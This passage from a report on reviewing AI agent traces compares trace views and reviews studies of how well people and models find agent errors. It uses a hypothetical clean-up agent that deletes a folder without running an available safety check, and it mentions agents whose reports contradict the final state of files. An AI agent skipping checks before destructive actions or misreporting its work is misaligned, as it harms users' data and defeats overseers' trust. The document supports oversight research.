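Several viewers let users ask a model about a run. Laminar has a chat panel whose answers link to spans. In its example, a user asks which sub-agent was slowest and why. The answer names one that took 38.2 seconds and links to a 30-second model call that accounts for most of the delay, which the user can open to check the time.

Laminar argues that these links let a reader "see immediately" when an answer is wrong. This is true when the answer misstates what a cited span contains, but not when it omits something important.

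Suppose a reviewer asks why the clean-up agent deleted the folder. The model's answer is that the runbook listed the folder as safe to delete and that deleting it would free 61 GB, with links to the runbook search and the list of volumes. Both links support the answer, but it omits that the runbook page was 14 months old and that the agent had a tool for checking whether production was using the folder. The agent never called that tool, so the trace has no span for it that the answer could link to.

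A reviewer who already suspected a missing check could ask about it directly. Suh and colleagues argue similarly that questions to a research agent help people who know what they are looking for, but that reviewers also have to discover which decisions deserve attention. Participants in their study could ask the agent questions in the chat-log version too, and one said they needed precise prompts to get the same information there.

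Links also don't show whether the model received the whole record. In an example from Meridian Labs, the function that prepares a transcript for a model to analyse leaves out system messages by default. If those messages contain the agent's instructions, the model may be asked whether the agent broke instructions that the model never saw.

*View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) describes software that produces a full text version of the run, a short version with one line per tool call, and a version filtered for a particular question. All three use the line numbers of the full version, which makes omissions easier to notice. If a filtered version jumps from line 40 to line 900, the reader can see how much was skipped and find those lines in the full version.

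A reviewer can also ask for something they can check. For example, they could ask for a list of every tool the agent had and how many times it called each one, then compare that list with the tool definitions and the tree. The list should show zero calls to `check_mounts`. Asking for evidence that the decision was unsound may also bring up spans that an explanation would leave out.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend questioning a model to form hypotheses and find transcripts worth reading. They say people should also read some raw transcripts in full, but that for a particular moment, reading about five turns on either side can help more. In their example, agents scored surprisingly badly on a security test. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases where the agent refused to continue, but reading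 the transcripts revealed refusals worded differently.

### Choosing a view

Many products now offer several views of the same run. HoneyHive has five, including a span tree, a timeline and a message thread. Arize's *Create custom views with Alyx* describes an assistant that builds a view on request, such as a list of every tool call with its inputs and outputs. That list can help readers find actions that changed something.

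To judge one of those actions, a reviewer should usually read the transcript around it and then open the original model call. The model call is better evidence because a transcript may shorten, fold or rearrange what the agent read.

| Review task | Where to start | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Find the actions that changed something | List of tool calls with their arguments | Model replies, for tools that the provider ran itself |
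| Judge whether a choice was sound | Transcript around the action | Full input and tool definitions of the model call that chose it |
| Find out what a sub-agent was asked to do | Sub-agent's card in the transcript | The steps inside the card, even if its final message looks normal |
| See which steps overlapped or caused a delay | Waterfall or time strip | Times of the individual spans |
| Decide whether the agent or a service was at fault | Waterfall that includes the service's spans | The result the agent received |
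| Follow a conversation across several traces | Agent Timeline or another view grouped by conversation id | Messages in the earlier turns |
| Check whether spans are missing or misplaced | Span tree | Root span, parent ids and the raw attributes |
| Find directions the agent rejected | Branching diagram, such as the one in Atlas | Tool definitions, for options it never considered |
| Find out who approved an action | Approval events, if the software records them | The exact arguments the approver saw |
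| Answer a specific question about a long run | Chat panel with links to spans | The linked spans, then the steps around them that the answer left out |
| Find the same missing check in many runs | Query over the stored spans | Transcripts of a sample of the matches |

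## How well people and models find errors in agent traces

Engineers have read traces as waterfalls for more than a decade, but few researchers have tested how well anyone finds errors that way. *A Qualitative Interview Study of Distributed Tracing Visualisation* (Davidson, Wall and Mace, 2023) found "no known rigorous justification" for the design. Since 2025, several teams have built collections of agent traces with labelled errors and used them mostly to test models rather than human reviewers.

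### What engineers could not do with waterfalls

Davidson and colleagues interviewed six people at two large internet companies, all with at least five years' experience of distributed tracing. Four built or maintained tracing tools, and the other two only used them. Each person had two interviews of one to two hours, and in the second the researchers watched them work with their own tools.

The engineers used traces mainly to find out which service had caused a problem, so that they could contact the right team. They usually began with statistics about many requests and opened a single trace late in the investigation, to test a particular suspicion. At that point they ran into several difficulties:

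- To compare two traces, they had to open them in separate browser windows and look back and forth.
- They couldn't search a trace by most of its attributes, so some resorted to the browser's own text search.
- A single trace didn't show whether its times were normal for that kind of request.
- Some viewers couldn't display very large traces.
- When a trace looked odd, they often couldn't tell whether data was missing or the viewer had a fault, and some threw the trace away.

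Davidson and colleagues also checked the features of 14 tools, including the two companies' own. All 14 had a waterfall view, but only two offered even partial support for comparing traces.

A person reviewing an agent would have the same difficulties. For example, comparing the clean-up run with one where the agent did call `check_mounts` would require switching between windows. But the engineers were looking for slow or broken services, which show up in timing, status and structure. Nobody measured how often they found the right service, and six experts can identify problems with a tool but are too few to show how common those problems are.

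### TRAIL: errors that people marked in spans

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find errors in agent runs recorded as OpenTelemetry spans. They collected 148 traces containing 1,987 spans. Most of the traces came from a team of agents that answered questions by searching the web, and 31 came from a single agent that fixed software bugs. The researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions, such as limits on how much it could print, to provoke more mistakes.

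Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging read the spans in order. For each error, they recorded its span, category, evidence and impact. They marked 841 errors in 575 spans. The first reading took about 30 minutes for a web-research trace and 40 minutes for a bug-fixing trace. With four rounds of checking, each trace took nearly two hours in total.

To measure agreement, reviewers checked 63 of the traces and changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues call this high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than the low percentage suggests. The reviewers apparently corrected existing labels instead of labelling the traces from scratch, and people tend to accept a label that is already there. Most spans also contain no error. If the 1,141 reviewed spans had errors at the same rate as the whole collection, about 330 of them contained errors.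 The reviewers changed about 62 spans, nearly a fifth as many.

At publication, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score. It identified both the span and the category for 18% of errors in the web-research traces and 5% in the bug-fixing ones. Three of the eight models couldn't process the bug-fixing traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

Scores have risen since then. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called Sauron, in which a model searches the trace piece by piece and generates claims about what happened. A separate step compares each claim with the part of the trace it cites and rejects claims that the evidence doesn't support. The table compares Sauron with models that read the whole trace in one pass. F1 combines the share of real problems found with the share of reported problems that were real, and a perfect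 score is 1.

| Checker | Traces | F1 for error categories | Error spans found | Span and category both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass (2025) | Web research | 0.39 | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one pass (2026) | Web research | 0.46 | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron (2026) | Web research | 0.53 | 73% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass (2025) | Bug fixing | 0.15 | 24% | 5% |
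| GPT-5.6 Sol, one pass (2026) | Bug fixing | 0.47 | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron (2026) | Bug fixing | 0.68 | 43% | 10% |

In a single pass, the newer model was better at naming the kinds of error in a trace but no better at finding the spans that contained them. Most of the improvement in locating errors came from searching the trace and checking the evidence. Sauron cost about $5.70 per trace with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $1.40 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and it found slightly more of the error spans with Terra. Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per trace.

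False alarms don't affect the scores in the last two columns of the table. A checker that marked every span would find 100% of the error spans but be useless to a reviewer. Other researchers also use the same names for different measures, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines joint accuracy as the share of a model's reported errors that are correct, whereas Sanayei and colleagues use the share of annotated errors that the model found.

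Some TRAIL error categories, such as rate limits, timeouts and failed logins, usually show in a span's status. Repeated tool calls show in the run's structure. Someone has to read the text to find most of the others, including invented facts, misread tool results and ignored instructions. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions make up 42% of all the errors, while system failures are rare.

The models' scores don't consistently follow this division. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.70 for agents drifting from their goal and 0.67 for agents misreading tool results, both of which require reading to find. It scored lower, at 0.57, for setup problems such as missing permissions, which often produce an error message. But nearly every model scored zero for agents losing track of something in their context. Most also scored below 0.1 for agents choosing the wrong tool, which is close to the kind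 of decision a reviewer has to judge. OpenAI's o3 was the main exception there, with 0.53.

### Who&When: finding the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied only failed runs. Their collection, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, the annotators identified the agent responsible and the decisive step, which the researchers define as

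*t*\* = the earliest step *t* such that correcting the action at *t* would turn the failure into a success

Three experts in AI agents spent 84.3 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. To follow a run, they sometimes had to visit the websites the agent had visited and check whether the missing information was there. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels. They disagreed about some of these and settled them by discussion. An engineer with less time per run probably won't do better.

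Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until the model saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2%. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero.

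An approximate answer could still help a reviewer. When given the whole log from the hand-designed system, GPT-4o identified the exact error step only about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time. Some of those logs had only 5 to 17 steps, though, so five steps either way could cover most of the run.

As of October 2026, the best published accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 52% for the automatically generated systems and 28% for the hand-designed one (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*). The paper compares such scores with rules that don't read the run. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the generated systems, and always naming the last step is right 12% of the time for the hand-designed one. The recent methods clearly beat these rules, but in 2025 none of the three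 methods tested with GPT-4o scored above 9% on the hand-designed system, and a combination of two of them reached 12%, about the same as the last-step rule.

On other collections, the rules are hard to outperform. Naagarajan and Streif also examined simulated customer-service agents, and in three of their sets the last step was the one labelled as the error 67% to 96% of the time. Many of these agents had given up, and the labelling rule places such a failure at the point where the agent stops. The researchers also replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66. In the other 530, the exact location of the error was partly a matter of convention.

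Who&When doesn't label its mistakes by whether they show in timing, status or text, so we can't use it to tell whether one kind is easier to find. The customer-service runs allow a rough comparison, because Naagarajan and Streif also tested how well different signals separate failed runs from successful ones. They measured the chance that a signal ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 50%. Counting steps scored 72%. Mistral-24B, a language model that read the runs, labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence scored 43%.

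The structure of the traces was more informative than one model's reading of their text, but the step count scored 77% on airline tasks and only 59% on retail tasks. A high count also doesn't identify a bad decision, since a careful agent may take more steps than a careless one.

### Faults visible in status, timing and text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, come closest to testing the difference directly. They ran five multi-agent applications and planted ten types of fault in the tools, model calls, safety checks and messages between agents, which produced 250 faulty traces. They added 25 traces without faults, removed all signs of the planted faults, and asked five models to name the fault.

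The models received one line per span, giving the span's name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of its output. The table groups the faults by where the evidence appears and shows how often a model's top three guesses included the correct fault.

| Evidence | Planted faults | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Failed tool; timeout between agents | 45 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
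| Timing | Slow tool; slow reply from another agent | 22 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Structure | Same call repeated; wrong tool; wrong agent | 14 of 75 | 15 of 75 |
| Output size | Oversized response | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Text | Corrupted tool output; safety check that wrongly passed a request | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The models found nearly all the faults that the software had already marked as errors, but very few that required understanding the text. They also missed many faults visible in the numbers. DeepSeek-v4-pro recognised only 2 of the 25 loops, although the input included a count of identical calls. A simple rule that flagged three identical calls might have caught most of the loops, but the researchers left rule-based detectors for later work.

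The low scores for text faults may partly reflect the short previews, because a corrupted value could lie outside them. But giving DeepSeek-v4-pro the full traces didn't help overall. Its first guess was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% with the short lines, and the full traces cost 8.6 times as much to process. DeepSeek-v4-pro was the strongest model in the test, and the best models now available might do better.

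The researchers also gave some of the models a normal run of the same task to compare against, a comparison that the engineers in the interview study wanted to make but found difficult with their tools. With the normal run, Qwen3-14B's detection rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. The comparison didn't help with the text faults. The models found slightly fewer of the corrupted outputs, and they still couldn't recognise a wrongly passed safety check, because the check had also passed in the normal run.

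This supports using the waterfall and simple numerical checks to look for unusual runs, as long as the viewer shows what a usual run looks like. It gives no reason to expect those checks to find a badly chosen argument such as `/mnt/backup-old`.

### How far a one-second delay spreads

Even a fault in timing may be hard to locate. Seyedghorban and colleagues used llmmas-otel, their tracing tool, to plant one-second delays in two systems that write software. They gave each system 30 tasks and ran every task five times without a fault, five times with a delay in the first model call, and five times with a delay in a message between two agents. They then calculated

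amplification = extra running time ÷ planted delay

In a small demonstration with two agents, the average was 1.05 for the delayed model call and 1.30 for the delayed message. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test programs, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, so runs with a one-second delay in the model call took about 48 seconds longer on average.

The medians for ChatDev were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very slow runs must have raised the averages. Seyedghorban and colleagues think the delays cascaded through later steps. Some of the extra time may instead be ordinary variation, because agents can take different routes through the same task and a delay doesn't change the text a model reads.

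Either way, the delayed span would be only one second longer than usual, and almost all the extra time would be in other spans. A reviewer who went straight to the longest bar could miss the original fault. The experiment measured only running time, so it doesn't show how often people or models would find the delay. It also included no faults visible only in text.

### Models do better with something specific to check

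Models are much more accurate when someone tells them what to look for. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, which people had judged against 2,586 written requirements, such as consulting a particular bank account before reporting a total. The agent had failed to meet about 30% of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron identified these failures with an F1 of 0.96. It disagreed with the human verdict in 65 cases, all but three of which were about how to interpret the requirement, not about what had happened.

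A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each with one run containing a planted fault and a clean version of it. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other checkers that received the full trace detected 84% and 74% of the faults, with false alarms on 13% and 7% of the clean runs.

These two did especially badly when the agent's account contradicted the final state of the files or data. They flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones, even though one of them could inspect the final state as well as the trace. Sauron caught most of these faults by checking the agent's actions against the final state. A reviewer may need to do the same, because a trace can record a change that never took effect.

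These are the best results in any of the studies, but Sauron's developers ran the tests themselves, on runs from an internal collection. Even with a 2% false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when faults are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 runs contain a fault, Sauron would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag 198 others, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Someone also has to write the requirements before a checker like Sauron can use them. On TRAIL, where Sauron had only general error categories to look for, it identified the span and category of fewer than half the errors.

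### Finding a failure is not judging a decision

The planted faults were mostly in the agent's environment, such as a slow tool or a corrupted result. The researchers chose when and where each fault occurred, so its time and place are certain. An agent's own misjudgement, such as trusting a 14-month-old runbook page, may develop over several steps, none of them obviously wrong. Finding planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer or model would notice a bad choice by the agent.

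Finding the cause of a failure is also different from judging whether a decision was sound. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes failure analysis as determining whether an agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. None of these questions is about what the agent could reasonably have known.

Under the definition in Who&When, a sound deletion would still be the decisive step if it did damage because `check_mounts` returned a false result. An unsound deletion that happened to do no harm would not count, because the run succeeded.

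Most of the runs in these collections had visible problems. Every run in Who&When had failed. TRAIL's annotators found errors in 144 of 148 traces, so a checker that always reported an error would be right for 97% of them. *CodeTracer* (2026) describes a collection of coding runs selected for "clear failure cascades" and enough evidence in the record. Such runs are useful for learning how failures develop, but they don't show how well people or models would spot an unsound decision in an ordinary run that ended well.

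### The missing comparison of views

None of these studies had people review the same agent runs in a waterfall, a tree and a transcript. The user tests of VibeTrace and Atlas didn't either; they compared new visualizations with text logs. The nearest precedent is a study on ordinary web services, mentioned in *Enhancing Trace Visualizations for Microservices Performance Analysis* (2023), in which Sambasivan and colleagues compared three ways of displaying the results of an automatic search for performance problems. Laminar's argument that transcripts suit agents better is plausible, but it still needs a test like the following.

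1. Prepare 24 pairs of runs. In every run, the task succeeds and nothing is damaged. One version contains an unsound decision and the other is sound.
2. In 12 pairs, make the difference visible in the structure. For example, the agent calls `check_mounts` before deleting an unused folder in one version and skips it in the other.
3. In the other 12 pairs, keep the span names, times and statuses identical and change only the text. In one version, `check_mounts` reports that nobody is using the folder. In the other, it warns that its list is out of date, and the agent deletes the folder anyway.
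4. Ask several experts to judge every run independently from the full record, and replace any pair on which they disagree.
5. Randomly assign each reviewer to the waterfall, the tree or the transcript. Let them open the same text in all three, so that only the layout differs.
6. Show each reviewer one version from every pair, with 12 sound runs and 12 unsound ones in random order. Don't tell them how many are unsound.
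7. Ask them to identify any unsound decision and explain what was wrong with it. Record how many they find, how many sound runs they flag and how long they take.

Using only successful runs prevents reviewers from inferring an error from a bad outcome. Without the sound versions, a reviewer who flags everything would appear excellent. A simple overall score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who finds 80% of the unsound decisions and flags 30% of the sound runs scores 50 points, and one who flags every run scores zero.

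The experiment would need a fair number of people. Suppose transcript readers find 70% of the unsound decisions and waterfall readers find 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements of unsound runs needed for each view is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

This assumes that all the judgements are independent, but each reviewer makes 12 of them, and some people are better at the task than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, to about 189. That requires 16 reviewers for each view, or 48 in all. At half an hour per run, roughly what the annotators of TRAIL and Who&When needed for a first reading or a label, the reviewers would spend 576 hours. Shorter runs would reduce that time but would also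 make the waterfall and the tree easier to read.

The analysis should separate the two kinds of pair. If transcript readers do better only when the difference is in the text, a team could keep using the tree to look for missing checks and use the transcript to judge what the agent did with the results. If they do better on both kinds without raising more false alarms, viewers for agents should show the transcript first. The experiment should also include some unsound decisions that agents made naturally, since reviewers may notice an edited run for reasons unrelated to the decision.
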